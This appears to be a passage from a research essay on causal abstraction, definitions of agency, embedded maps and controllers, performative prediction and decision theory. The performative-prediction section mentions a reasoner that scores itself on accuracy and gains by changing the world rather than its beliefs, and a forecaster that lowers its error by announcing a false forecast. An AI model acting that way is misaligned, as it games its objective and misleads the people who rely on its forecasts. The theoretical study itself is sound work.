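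In the contract example, the procedure finds an agent that chooses A for the sake of B if we label Terms as the mechanism variable of B and Memory as that of A, but finds no agent if we treat all four as ordinary variables. The equations, and what they imply the investor would do under a different contract, are the same either way, so the labels determine only whether we call her an agent.

The modeller must also choose what to include in the system. Suppose somebody replaces a heater with a device that cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch the device on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone does not adapt. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt. Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement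 learning in the same way, because the finished policy no longer adapts but the training process would have produced a different policy if the environment had been different. They think this helps explain where simple agents get their goals.

### Agency as an optional reading

The opposing view also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In what he calls the intentional stance, we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that agents act for reasons. Others emphasise that an observer adopts the stance, and ask which systems can be treated this way.

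Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine that receives inputs, changes its internal state and produces outputs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly.) An interpretation map ψ assigns each internal state m a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states of some world. The interpretation also includes a model κ of that world, which gives the probability of the next hidden state h′ and next input i, given the current hidden state h and the machine's action a.

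The beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires. If input i takes the machine from state m to state m′, and the model gives that input a probability above zero, then

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h | m) / Σ_h,h″ κ(h″, i | h, a) ψ(h | m).

The numerator is the probability, according to the belief at m, that the hidden state becomes h′ and the input is i. The denominator is the total probability of that input. The equation is another commuting condition, with ψ in the role of the state map. Running the machine and then reading off its belief gives the same result as reading off its belief and then applying Bayes' rule.

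In the worked example, the machine's state is a single number m from 0 to 1, which ψ interprets as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. At m = 0 the machine takes action 1. According to the model, this action moves the world from state 2 to state 1 half the time, and input 1 then arrives with probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. If input 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's update formula for this case, 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2, also gives 0.25.

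So far the machine only has beliefs. To interpret it as an agent, Biehl and Virgo add a reward for each combination of hidden state and action, and require that the machine's output always be the best action given its belief.

Both requirements concern only the machine and the interpretation, not the machine's actual surroundings, so a system's beliefs can be consistent but wrong. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as an open problem for mathematicians, gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination. We can interpret the drone as reasoning perfectly about a world in which its map is correct. To count the map as faithful, we would also need a commuting condition between the drone's beliefs and the real streets.

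The requirements are also easy to meet. Any machine meets both if we choose a world with only one hidden state and a constant reward, because there is then nothing to learn and every action is equally good. Most systems also have more interesting interpretations, usually several. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) concludes that the choice among them is up to the observer and is not determined by the system.

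McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's policy, the probability of each output after any sequence of inputs and outputs, and ignore its internal state. They pair the policy with an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system need not be able to detect. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success. If a system's policy is optimal for an environment, an observer may attribute to the system the belief that it lives in that environment and the goal of succeeding there.

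McGregor and colleagues show that every system is optimal for something, at least trivially. They also prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. A deterministic policy always qualifies because there is an environment in which any departure from it permanently rules out success. A random policy can't be the only optimum because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, each of which would do equally well. The rock in the pipe behaves deterministically, so it can be modelled as an agent that believes it must stay exactly where it is.

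An observer also can't separate a system's beliefs from its goals by behaviour alone. In another of their examples, a system has two steps in which to succeed at least once. Its first step has a 90% chance of success, and it then enters room X if it succeeded and room Y if it failed. It can't tell the rooms apart. On the second step, one action succeeds in X and another succeeds in Y. The optimal choice is always the action for Y, because in X the system has already succeeded. An observer can explain everything the system will do by saying either that it thinks it is probably in X but needs only one success, or that it is certain it is in Y and wants to succeed from now on.

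*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by the same authors, concludes that its results call into question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. They doubt that "it believes it must do exactly this" would ever usefully explain a real agent, but their theory cannot rank this interpretation below the alternatives. They regard this as an important gap.

### Preferring the shorter description

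*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to rank descriptions of a system as an agent or a device. The paper describes a device by its table of inputs and outputs, and an agent by its goal. It starts with even odds that a system is an agent, then uses Bayes' rule to update those odds on the system's behaviour. Within each class, the prior can give more weight to shorter descriptions.

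A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo counts as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is borderline, since "heat when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature close to the target" are about equally short. The goal of doing exactly what one does would also rank poorly, because stating it requires describing all the behaviour.

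If devices include all computer programs, the evidence from a system's behaviour can favour the agent description over the device description by at most a fixed factor, however long we watch. This is because for each agent there is a device program that works out what the agent would do and does it. The program's description is longer than the agent's only by the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this equivalence between agents and devices by also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

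Kenton and colleagues object that if a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that citing a goal can't shorten it. They also object that the method uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent.

### Experiments that could decide

The theorem of McGregor and colleagues is consistent with the definition of Kenton and colleagues. The rock's behaviour is optimal for some imagined environment, and the rock would also stay put if somebody widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues change how a system's actions affect real outcomes and check whether its policy changes. McGregor and colleagues take the policy as given and leave the real environment out of their theory.

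They also differ about which goals to allow. McGregor and colleagues define a system's policy so that it includes the system's response to any new rule it learns of through its senses. A mouse that adapts over a thousand trials therefore has a single policy for all of them, and an observer can always say that its goal was to behave in exactly that way. An experiment on mechanisms can't rule out that description, but it can rule out a goal stated in terms of particular outcomes.

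Suppose a creature looks into two boxes and opens one. The left box contains an apple or some bread, and the right box contains cherries or dates.

| Left box | Right box | The creature opens |
|---|---|---|
| apple | cherries | right |
| bread | cherries | left |
| bread | dates | right |
| apple | dates | left |

If the creature always opened the box it preferred, it would prefer cherries to the apple, the apple to the dates, the dates to the bread and the bread to the cherries. No ranking of the four foods fits this cycle. Unless the creature is indifferent between all of them, the four observations rule out every goal that depends only on which food it gets. Wentworth had wondered whether anything of the form (A → B) → A could count as maximising some artificial utility. The answer is no if the utility depends only on the action and its result, but yes if it may also depend on which pair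 of boxes was on offer, because the goal can then list the four rows.

This suggests an experiment for deciding between an agent map and a device map of the same system. The observer first states the goal and the outcomes it concerns, then changes how actions lead to those outcomes in a way the system can detect. For the investor, the change could be the contract that pays 1.5 for any investment of at least 0.4. The agent map predicts an investment of 0.4 before anyone has shown her the contract. A goal defined as doing exactly what she does yields no prediction, because nobody can state it until she has acted. As a check, the observer can then cut her investment off from the payout and see whether she stops responding to changes in the payout. If she keeps passing these tests on new contracts, her agent map is faithful for questions about contracts.

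The result of the experiment depends on how long the experimenter waits. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, occurring over very different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. An experimenter who waits a minute after lowering the temperature will see only the person adapt. One who waits thousands of years will also see the species adapt, and could draw a diagram in which the species is the agent.

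## Maps and controllers inside the system being mapped

In the election example, the high-level diagram looks like a coarse copy of the detailed one. Both have arrows from advertisements to votes and from votes to the result, but the high-level diagram merges the votes into group totals. Wentworth pointed out that this resemblance can disappear if the territory contains embedded maps, which are parts of the territory that contain a model of another part. Controllers, which act on such models, can have the same effect. A high-level model can then predict well using arrows that don't exist in the physical system.

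### A street map that seems to follow the street

Suppose a city tosses a fair coin to decide whether its plan for a street includes a bridge. Builders follow the plan, and a printer draws a street map from the same plan without looking at the street. Let B be 1 if the plan includes the bridge, X be 1 if the bridge exists, and M be 1 if the printed map shows it. The territory has the equations X = B and M = B, so its diagram is X ← B → M. A high-level model with the same three variables has the equations X = B and M = X, so its diagram is B → X → M, as if the printer had drawn the map by looking at the street.

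| Intervention | M in the territory | M in the high-level model |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | B |
| do(B=1) | 1 | 1 |
| do(M=1) | 1 | 1 |
| do(X=1) | B | 1 |

Only the last row differs. If somebody builds a bridge that isn't in the plan, the printed map won't show it, but the high-level model predicts that the map will.

Wentworth's repair makes "set X" in the high-level model stand for setting both X and M in the territory, which here means building the bridge and reprinting the map. Both models then have X = M = 1, while B remains a coin toss. He admits this looks rather pointless in such a small example. Whether the repair makes the high-level model faithful depends on who chooses the intervention map ω.

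In Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, the modeller chooses ω. Suppose the only interventions allowed on the territory are doing nothing, setting B, and setting X and M together to the same value. Then the repair satisfies the commuting condition, and the high-level model is an exact transformation of the territory.

This repair stops working if people may also set M alone. In the territory, someone who has printed a map showing a bridge can then build the bridge, so do(M=1) comes before do(X=1, M=1). The repair translates these as do(M=1) and do(X=1), neither of which comes before the other, so it violates the requirement that ω preserve order. No other ω avoids the problem. Setting both variables is the only way to make X and M both 1 in the territory without touching the plan, so it must be the counterpart of do(X=1). Setting M alone is the only way to make M equal 1 while X still follows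 the plan, so it must be the counterpart of do(M=1). Lorenz and Tull drop the order requirement, so the repair is acceptable under their version of exact transformation, although plans with several steps may not carry over.

Beckers and Halpern compute ω from the state map τ, which here leaves every state unchanged. The states (B, X, M) compatible with setting X and M to 1 are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). These are exactly the high-level states with X = 1 and M = 1, so the intervention translates as do(X=1, M=1). To translate as do(X=1), it would also have to be compatible with (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Setting X alone does translate as do(X=1), but the two models disagree about that intervention, so the rule blocks the repair. The high-level model is still a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions never set X without also setting M, but then none of them tests the arrow from X to M.

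The repair is the same translation that Beckers and Halpern criticised in their example of two independent variables that people always set to the same value. Unlike those variables, X and M also agree when nobody interferes, because they share a plan. Englberger and Dhami rule out the high-level diagram more directly. In their framework, a map's diagram comes from merging or deleting variables of the territory, and either step leaves fewer than three variables.

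The imitation is also exact only if the plan fully determines the bridge. If builders depart from the plan 5% of the time, the printed map matches both the plan and the street in 95% of cases, and only the plan in the rest. Anyone who compares the plan, the street and the map in those remaining cases can tell that the printer worked from the plan, without having to build anything.

### A controller that works from a forecast

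Wentworth's second example adds a variable that responds to the embedded map. In a greenhouse with an automatic lamp, let B be 1 if the sky is clear and X be 1 if sunlight reaches the plants, so X = B. The lamp's controller estimates the sunlight from satellite pictures of the clouds, so its estimate M equals B. The controller turns the lamp on (Y = 1) when M is 0. The gardener's model leaves out M and has the diagram B → X → Y, in which the lamp comes on whenever the plants lack sun.

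The model works until somebody throws a sheet over the greenhouse on a clear day. The gardener expects the lamp to come on, but it stays off. As before, we can repair the model by translating "block the sun" as both covering the greenhouse and giving the controller a picture of a cloudy sky.

This time the repair still works when we compute ω from τ, because the gardener's model doesn't contain M. Setting X and M to 0 leaves B and Y free, and τ discards M, so τ maps the states this intervention allows onto exactly the high-level states with X = 0. The intervention therefore translates as do(X=0), and the lamp comes on in both models. The gardener's model is a τ-abstraction as long as nobody changes the sunlight or the estimate without changing the other to match. It isn't a strong abstraction, because the sheet alone also translates as do(X=0) but has a different effect on the lamp.

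We could instead merge the sunlight and the estimate into a single variable with four values. Englberger and Dhami's rules allow this, and the resulting diagram has the same shape as the gardener's. But if we then group the values that have the same effect on the lamp, only the estimate remains. The controller's estimate therefore predicts the lamp reliably, while the sunlight predicts it only when the estimate is right. If the controller had a light sensor next to the plants, the sheet would turn the lamp on, and leaving out M would be an ordinary simplification.

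### The thermostat

A thermostat shows the same effect with a feedback loop. Suppose that every hour, a room's temperature T moves halfway to the outdoor temperature O, and a heater adds H degrees. The thermostat raises H slightly whenever the room is colder than the knob setting K and lowers H slightly whenever the room is warmer. Temperature affects the heater and the heater affects later temperature, so the physical arrows between T and H run both ways, though always forward in time.

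The system can settle only where T = K, since otherwise the thermostat keeps adjusting the heater. At that point the heater replaces the lost heat, so H = (K − O)/2. With the knob at 20°C, the heater settles at 5 degrees an hour if the outside temperature is 10°C and at 10 degrees an hour if it is 0°C. The room reaches 20°C in both cases.

Most people use a much simpler model, K → T with T = K. It correctly predicts that the temperature will end up at the knob's setting if somebody turns the knob, that the knob won't move if somebody holds the room at 15°C by other means, and that the two will agree if nobody interferes. It can't be used for short-run questions, because an hour after somebody turns the knob from 20 to 22, the room is still close to 20°C.

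The theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues about replacing a process with the state it settles into covers linear processes whose noise stays constant over time and in which each step brings any two states closer together. A simpler thermostat that halves the gap between the room and the setting every hour meets these conditions, and their formula gives T = K. The thermostat above doesn't meet them, because if somebody holds the room at 15°C with the knob at 20, the heater's output keeps rising and never settles. But the simple model leaves out the heater, and we can check directly that its two variables settle at the predicted values whether somebody holds the knob, the room or both.

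The model fails if somebody unplugs the heater, because the room then cools to the outdoor temperature. It also fails in extreme weather. If the heater can supply at most 12 degrees an hour and it is −10°C outside, the room can get no warmer than 14°C. The allowed interventions therefore have to exclude unplugging the heater, and the background conditions have to exclude extreme weather.

Wentworth describes the purpose of a feedback controller as making a system behave as if it had a different causal structure. A reader preferred to call this compressing the causal structure, since a thermostat's knob does affect the room through the heater. Compression fairly describes the arrow from the knob setting K to the room temperature T. But the outdoor temperature also affects the room, and the simple model needs no arrow for it because the thermostat cancels its long-run effect, which compressing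 a path wouldn't normally do.

### Detecting that somebody has intervened

Wentworth's last example is a variable that detects interventions on the model it belongs to. Suppose three perfect thermometers measure the same hidden temperature, and a detector D is 1 if their readings differ and 0 otherwise. When nobody interferes, D is always 0. If the room is at 18°C and somebody forces the second thermometer to read 30°C, D becomes 1. D misses an intervention only if the forced value is correct or if somebody forces all three readings to the same value. If the thermometers are slightly inaccurate, D has to test for outliers instead, and it can also miss small interventions.

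The detector works because its designer knew that the three readings share a cause. It is therefore an embedded, though very incomplete, map of the system's causal structure. It can't distinguish interference from a broken thermometer, since both make one reading stop following the temperature.

A detector would also show that the printed map doesn't change when the street does. Let D be 1 if the bridge and the printed map disagree. If somebody sets X to 1, D is 1 in the territory whenever the plan has no bridge, but always 0 in the high-level model. Under Wentworth's repair, D is 0 in both models, because X and M are set together and so always agree.

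Detectors make it harder to learn about a system by experimenting on its parts. Suppose a heating system follows the median of the three thermometers, so a single odd reading has no effect. If an experimenter forces one thermometer to read 30°C, the heating stays on, although it would switch off if the room were really at 30°C. A high-level model that keeps only the median handles this correctly. The other two readings could still give any median, so the rule that computes ω from τ correctly translates the intervention as doing nothing. Forcing all three thermometers to 30°C translates as setting the median to 30°C.

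### Map-making processes and a conjecture

In *Cartographic Processes*, from August 2019, Wentworth tries to say what these examples have in common. A cartographic process is a causal process that produces a map from a territory, so that the map can be used to reliably answer some class of questions about the territory. For a street map of New York, the process includes the streets, the surveyors, their equipment and the printing, and the questions are about distances and which streets connect. The territory can be the whole process, including the map.

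Wentworth uses "process" to mean the physical steps that produce a map, not the human intention to make one, and no human needs to be involved. He claims that one physical system can model another only if the two are causally connected. In a digital thermometer, for example, the territory is the average energy of the air molecules and the map is the display.

A thermostat is the same arrangement with the roles swapped. The number on its display is the territory and the air in the room is the map, because the heater and its circuits make the air's temperature match the number. Wentworth credits a conversation with another researcher for the idea that any controller can be seen as a map-maker running in the other direction. He therefore treats maps and controllers together, since in both cases a complicated process makes the world behave as if a single arrow ran from one thing to another.

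This led him to an informal conjecture about how interventions and counterfactuals on a map can correspond to those on a territory. If the territory's causal structure implies the map's, he proposed, any such correspondence combines coarse-graining (merging groups of variables) with embedded map-making processes. Intuitively, either the arrows already line up, or something like a controller is needed to make the system behave as if they did.

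Nobody seems to have stated the conjecture exactly, and its truth depends on how one fills in the details. If "correspondence" means exact transformation, Beckers and Halpern's independent variables are a problem for the conjecture. When people always set the two variables to the same value, a model in which one copies the other gives the right answers, even though nothing has been merged and no causal process connects them. The condition that the territory implies the map's causal structure presumably excludes this case, but then the conjecture depends heavily on that condition, which needs a definition.

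The conjecture does better with τ-abstractions that allow only some interventions. The gardener's model, for example, drops one variable and relies on an embedded controller for the arrow from sunlight to lamp. Strong abstractions are harder to classify. In the earlier example with a switch, Z1 copies X1 and Z2 copies X2, but the switch determines where in the territory each copy is, so this isn't coarse-graining into separate groups. If we called the copying a map-making process, the conjecture would exclude very little, because almost any effect carries some information about its cause and so almost any arrow would qualify.

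The closest exact result is Englberger and Dhami's theorem about which diagrams can be maps of a given diagram. It makes the coarse-graining half precise, but its definition of abstraction excludes a printed map that seems to follow the street. An exact version of the other half would have to specify which processes count as map-making without referring to the arrows those processes are supposed to explain.

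### Predictions that change what they predict

So far the embedded maps have been inaccurate only when somebody interfered with the system, but a map can also become inaccurate because people respond to what it shows. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth imagines a troll in New York's transport department who checks Google's traffic map and quickly closes roads to make it wrong. Drivers can also make it wrong by accident if enough of them follow it to the emptiest road.

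Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. The short road takes 10 minutes and the long road takes 20, plus one minute for every 50 drivers on that road. The table shows what happens if everybody follows the map's recommendation.

| Recommendation | Short road | Long road |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody takes the short road | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Everybody takes the long road | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
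| Each driver gets the short road with probability 3/4 | about 25 minutes | about 25 minutes |

If the map recommends the same road to everybody, that road becomes the slower one. If it randomises its recommendations, about 750 drivers take the short road, and a forecast of 25 minutes on both roads comes true. No driver could save time by ignoring the recommendation, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Wentworth has this outcome in mind when he says that the map-makers should randomise.

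Randomising is less useful against the troll. If he can see the published map before he acts, he can falsify it no matter how Google chose what to publish. Randomising helps only if he has to commit to an action before he sees the map. If Google then chooses between "open" and "closed" by tossing a fair coin, the map will be right half the time.

We usually test whether a map is faithful by comparing its predictions with what happens in the territory, but here what happens depends on which map somebody publishes. We therefore have to ask whether each possible prediction would be true once published. Economists studied this question long before Wentworth raised it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false.

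*Performative Prediction* (2023) describes Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 answer to whether a prediction can come true when publishing it affects the outcome. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows if somebody publishes the prediction p. The prediction comes true if R(p) = p. If predictions and outcomes both range from 0 to 1 and R is continuous, such a prediction always exists. The economist Herbert Simon argued for this using a square whose rising diagonal marks the points where the outcome equals the prediction. The graph of R can be drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, so it has to touch the diagonal somewhere.

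*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example of what happens when R jumps. A forecaster publishes the probability of many Covid-19 cases. If the probability is above 1/2, the authorities impose social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. Every forecast is therefore wrong. Choosing a forecast at random doesn't help, because the authorities react to whichever one they receive. But if they imposed distancing with a probability equal to the forecast, a forecast of 50% would be correct. The traffic example works for a similar reason, since the map can send any share of drivers down each road.

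The forecaster can also avoid this problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, many cases without distancing and few cases with it. Both are correct whatever the authorities decide, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through their decision. In this respect, a map that shows what would happen under each choice is safer than one that predicts what people will choose. The traffic map could similarly show how long each road takes for a given number of drivers, and it would stay correct whichever roads drivers chose. However, the authorities will choose distancing, so nobody will find out whether the forecast for doing nothing was right.

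In other cases, more than one prediction would be correct. Suppose depositors empty a bank if a forecast puts its chance of failure above 1/2, and otherwise leave their money there. A forecast of certain failure would then be correct, and so would a forecast of certain survival. The two are equally accurate, but depositors are better off if the bank survives. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reaches a similar conclusion about calibrated predictions, for which, roughly, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. One can always find such predictions efficiently, even for events that the predictions influence, but they are not always desirable.

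Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't reliably produce accurate predictions either. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who can't influence the outcome scores best by reporting the probability they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when forecasts do influence outcomes, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that results from announcing it. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.2 + 0.5p when the forecast is p. The only correct forecast is 40%, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 0% lowers the chance of failure to 20% and has an expected squared error of only 0.2, so a forecaster who wants to minimise this error will announce that the bank can't fail.

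### What kind of thing a belief is

Wentworth recognised that talk of equilibrium requires some account of the map's objective, and he expected the theory of maps that don't describe themselves to supply one. The bank example makes this harder to believe, because a map with influence requires a choice between low error and correct probabilities. The two go together for a map with no influence, so the simpler theory can leave that choice open.

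Demski wanted map-makers to watch for catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies, and also warned that a reasoner that scores itself on accuracy may have an incentive to improve its score by changing the world instead of its beliefs.

Demski's deeper worry was about what the score should apply to. Statements that don't refer to themselves can reasonably be treated as true or false, with some allowance for vagueness. A sentence that asserts its own falsehood can't be either, and some logicians respond by changing what a truth value is. Beliefs might need a similar change. One existing approach uses reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. Demski thought this works to an extent but isn't obviously right, because it uses probability for two things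 that may be fundamentally different. One is ordinary uncertainty. The other is having to treat something as random because any definite belief about it would make itself false.

He also doubted that equilibrium would remain a basic concept, since a reasoner has to find the equilibrium somehow. In the traffic example, a map that sends everybody to whichever road was faster yesterday will alternate between the two roads forever. A map that moves a few drivers each day towards the faster road will approach the equilibrium, a 750 to 250 split.

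Wentworth was more confident that the right account would look like probability. He thought it still needed an interpretation covering both uncertainty and the randomness used in games, and that a theory of throwing away information would provide one. His evidence was a puzzle in which somebody rolls two dice, sees the result, and wants to forget everything about the sum while remembering as much else as possible. A reader suggested that if the dice show 3 and 5, the person could make up a random pair for each of the other ten possible sums and remember only that the result was one of the eleven pairs. Wentworth added that each pair should carry the original probability of its sum, such as 1/36 for a sum of 2.

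The puzzle shows that a reasoner can have reason to randomise its own beliefs without any opponent or self-reference. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of randomness are the same, because the dice have already landed and the made-up pairs only hide the result. In the Covid-19 example, there is no result to hide until somebody publishes a forecast.

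## Symmetry: repeated structure and copies of an agent

An embedded agent's map has to leave out most of the world, unless the world's structure repeats. Wentworth's 2019 question about maps concerned this exception. He asked about causal diagrams with symmetry, in which the same sub-diagram occurs many times, so a finite description covers all the copies. Repetition allows a small map to be exact, but it makes interventions ambiguous, because "change this part" can mean one copy or all of them. If the repeated part is an agent's own decision process, the two readings can lead to opposite actions.

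### Unrolling a program

Wentworth's example is a program that computes factorials:

f(n) = 1 if n = 0, and n × f(n − 1) otherwise.

The causal diagram for f has a block of variables for each call. A block contains the input n, a check on whether n is 0, the product of n and the next block's result, and an output. The output is 1 if the check succeeds and the product if it fails. One arrow carries n − 1 down to the next block, and another carries that block's result back up. The blocks are identical, so a one-line description is enough to specify the whole infinite chain.

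The program can halt even though the chain never ends. When we run f(5), the blocks receive 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the sixth block returns 1 whatever the blocks below it would produce. A computer that calculates only the values it needs never reaches those lower blocks. If we run f(−1), no block ever receives 0, so the program runs forever. Wentworth sees the diagrams' ability to represent such programs as an advantage. A processor stuck in a loop is still doing something at each moment, which a model of only inputs and outputs would miss.

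The infinite chain doesn't fit the definition of a causal model neatly, because the equations for the blocks below 0 don't have a unique solution. They hold if f(−1), f(−2) and so on are all 0, but also if f(−1) = 2, f(−2) = −2, f(−3) = 1 and so on. This usually doesn't matter. But if somebody forces the check in the sixth block to fail, every solution gives f(0) = 0 × f(−1) = 0, and so f(5) = 0, while the actual program never finishes. The query class has to exclude such interventions.

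Now suppose we ask what f(5) would be if f(3) were 11. The intervention do(f(3)=11) fixes the output of the third block at 11.

| Call | No intervention | do(f(3)=11) |
|---|---|---|
| f(2) | 2 | 2 |
| f(3) | 6 | 11 |
| f(4) | 24 | 44 |
| f(5) | 120 | 220 |

In the diagram, f(3) is an event in a computer, and somebody could change it. The question sounds paradoxical if f(3) instead means the number 3 × 2 × 1, which can only be 6. We can therefore use these diagrams to turn questions about a computation into questions about ordinary interventions, without needing a theory of what would follow if arithmetic were different.

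Repeated structure also lets a finite map cover an unbounded territory. The physical world seems to follow the same laws at every place and time, so Wentworth thinks it has this structure too. A simulation of the planets, for example, repeatedly applies one rule to compute each moment's positions and velocities from those of the moment before. Even a short rule can take a long time to compute with if it must be applied many times. The definition of f specifies f(1,000,000), but computing it this way takes a million multiplications.

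### Repeated parts, short programs and quantum physics

Wentworth wanted a learner to prefer diagrams with short descriptions, where only reusing a sub-diagram can shorten a description. A reader doubted that this differs from preferring short programs in general, because some systems made entirely of repeated parts can simulate any computer. In one such system, Rule 110, every cell in a row updates by the same rule, based only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Any short program should then have a description in terms of repeated parts that is longer by at most a fixed amount.

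Wentworth answered with two sequences of digits. The sequence 123123123… contains copies of itself, while 123456789101112… follows a simple rule but never starts repeating. Another reader replied that one can build such a rule into the repeating part by giving that part some extra information.

The readers seem to be right about length. A chain of identical blocks can produce the second sequence if each block adds 1 to the number it receives and writes down the result. Like the blocks of f, these blocks repeat even though their outputs differ. But rewriting a system in this way can change its causal structure. If we simulate the factorial program on a row of Rule 110 cells, forcing one cell to change needn't correspond to changing any single call to f. Two descriptions of similar length can therefore imply different effects of interventions.

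Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of learning agents, objected that quantum physics rules out an exact causal diagram of the universe. Measurements on distant particles can violate Bell's inequality, a limit on the correlations that an ordinary causal diagram of separate, local parts can produce. Wentworth replied that the diagram's state could be the whole wavefunction, quantum theory's description of the entire system, which changes over time according to a fixed equation. Kosoy answered that the result would be a single chain of states, with no separate parts and none of the observations people make. Wentworth thought that the wavefunction does have parts, although they don't correspond to places or everyday objects, and that a theory of abstraction should explain how they relate.

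Kosoy granted from the start that useful approximate descriptions of the world look like causal diagrams. Her objection is therefore a problem for exact maps of microscopic physics, but much less of one for maps of programs, streets or markets.

### One copy or all of them

A run of the factorial program contains only one call to f(3). The Fibonacci numbers are less convenient. The first two are fib(1) = fib(2) = 1, and each later one is the sum of the two before it, so

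fib(5) = fib(4) + fib(3) = (fib(3) + fib(2)) + fib(3).

Computing fib(5) recursively calls fib(3) twice, so the result is fib(3) + fib(2) + fib(3) = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. If we ask what fib(5) would be if fib(3) were 11, the answer depends on how many of those two calls we change. Setting either one to 11 gives 14, and setting both gives 23.

In *Logical Representation of Causal Models* (2020), Wentworth treats an intervention as an operation that takes one model and returns another. A repetitive system gives us two models, the short program and the unrolled diagram. If we add the line "if n is 3, return 11" to the program, every call to fib(3) changes and fib(5) returns 23. If we instead change the output of only one fib(3) call to 11 in the unrolled diagram, fib(5) returns 14. On a real computer, a programmer's mistake would change every call, while a memory fault might change only one.

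The diagram also depends on how the program computes its result, so two programs that compute the same function can have different causal diagrams. Many programmers would store fib(3) after computing it once and look it up the second time. The unrolled diagram then has only one fib(3), so setting it to 11 unambiguously gives 23.

A model with a single variable for "the value of fib(3)" gives the right answer if people always set both calls to the same value, but it cannot represent a fault in only one call. The model in which a printed map seems to follow the street had the same limitation, since it worked only if anyone who built a bridge also reprinted the map.

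### An agent with copies

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who plays a game against her psychological twin. The two reason in exactly the same way but sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. The table shows what the agent receives.

| Her choice | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
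| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, she compares actions by ordinary interventions on her own act. Her act doesn't affect her twin's, so an intervention leaves the twin's column unchanged. Defecting therefore gets her $1,000 more than cooperating in either column. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each leaves with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher David Lewis for this case.

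The alternative is to change all the copies at once. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) treats a decision as the output of a computation that other processes may also run. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he sums up the theory as choosing as though one controlled that output. Functional decision theory, which has since replaced it, keeps this idea. Both twins cooperate if their shared reasoning ends in cooperation, which gets her $1,000,000 rather than the $1,000 she gets if it ends in defection, so she cooperates.

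Both theories choose the action a with the highest expected value V, but they intervene on different variables:

- Causal: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- Functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Act is what this agent's body does, and Obs = x records her observations. FDT(P, G, x) is what the decision procedure returns, given beliefs P, a diagram G and observations x. Yudkowsky and Soares use the philosophical terms "token" for the individual act and "type" for the procedure's output. In the Fibonacci example, the causal theory changes one call to fib(3), and the functional theory changes both.

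An agent's copy can be another player or a predictor's model of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent also to take an open box with $1,000 in it. She has already left when the agent chooses. An ordinary intervention on the choice doesn't change the probability p that the closed box is full, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. But the predictor based her forecast on a model of the agent's reasoning, and that model is an embedded map. If we change the reasoning in both the agent and the model, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

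*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* attributes causal decision theory's losses to where the intervention cuts the diagram. The cut separates the act from the agent's source code, which the predictor's forecast depended on. The calculation therefore uses the base rate as the probability that the closed box is full, whatever the agent does.

Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the contents of the box are already fixed, and that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this argument to the philosopher James Joyce. It relies on a comparison with an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Smoking itself does no harm in this case, so it would be silly to give it up in the hope of not having the lesion. Likewise, leaving the $1,000 behind can't put money in the closed box. A predictor could also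 reward people for choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't show that alphabetical choice is rational.

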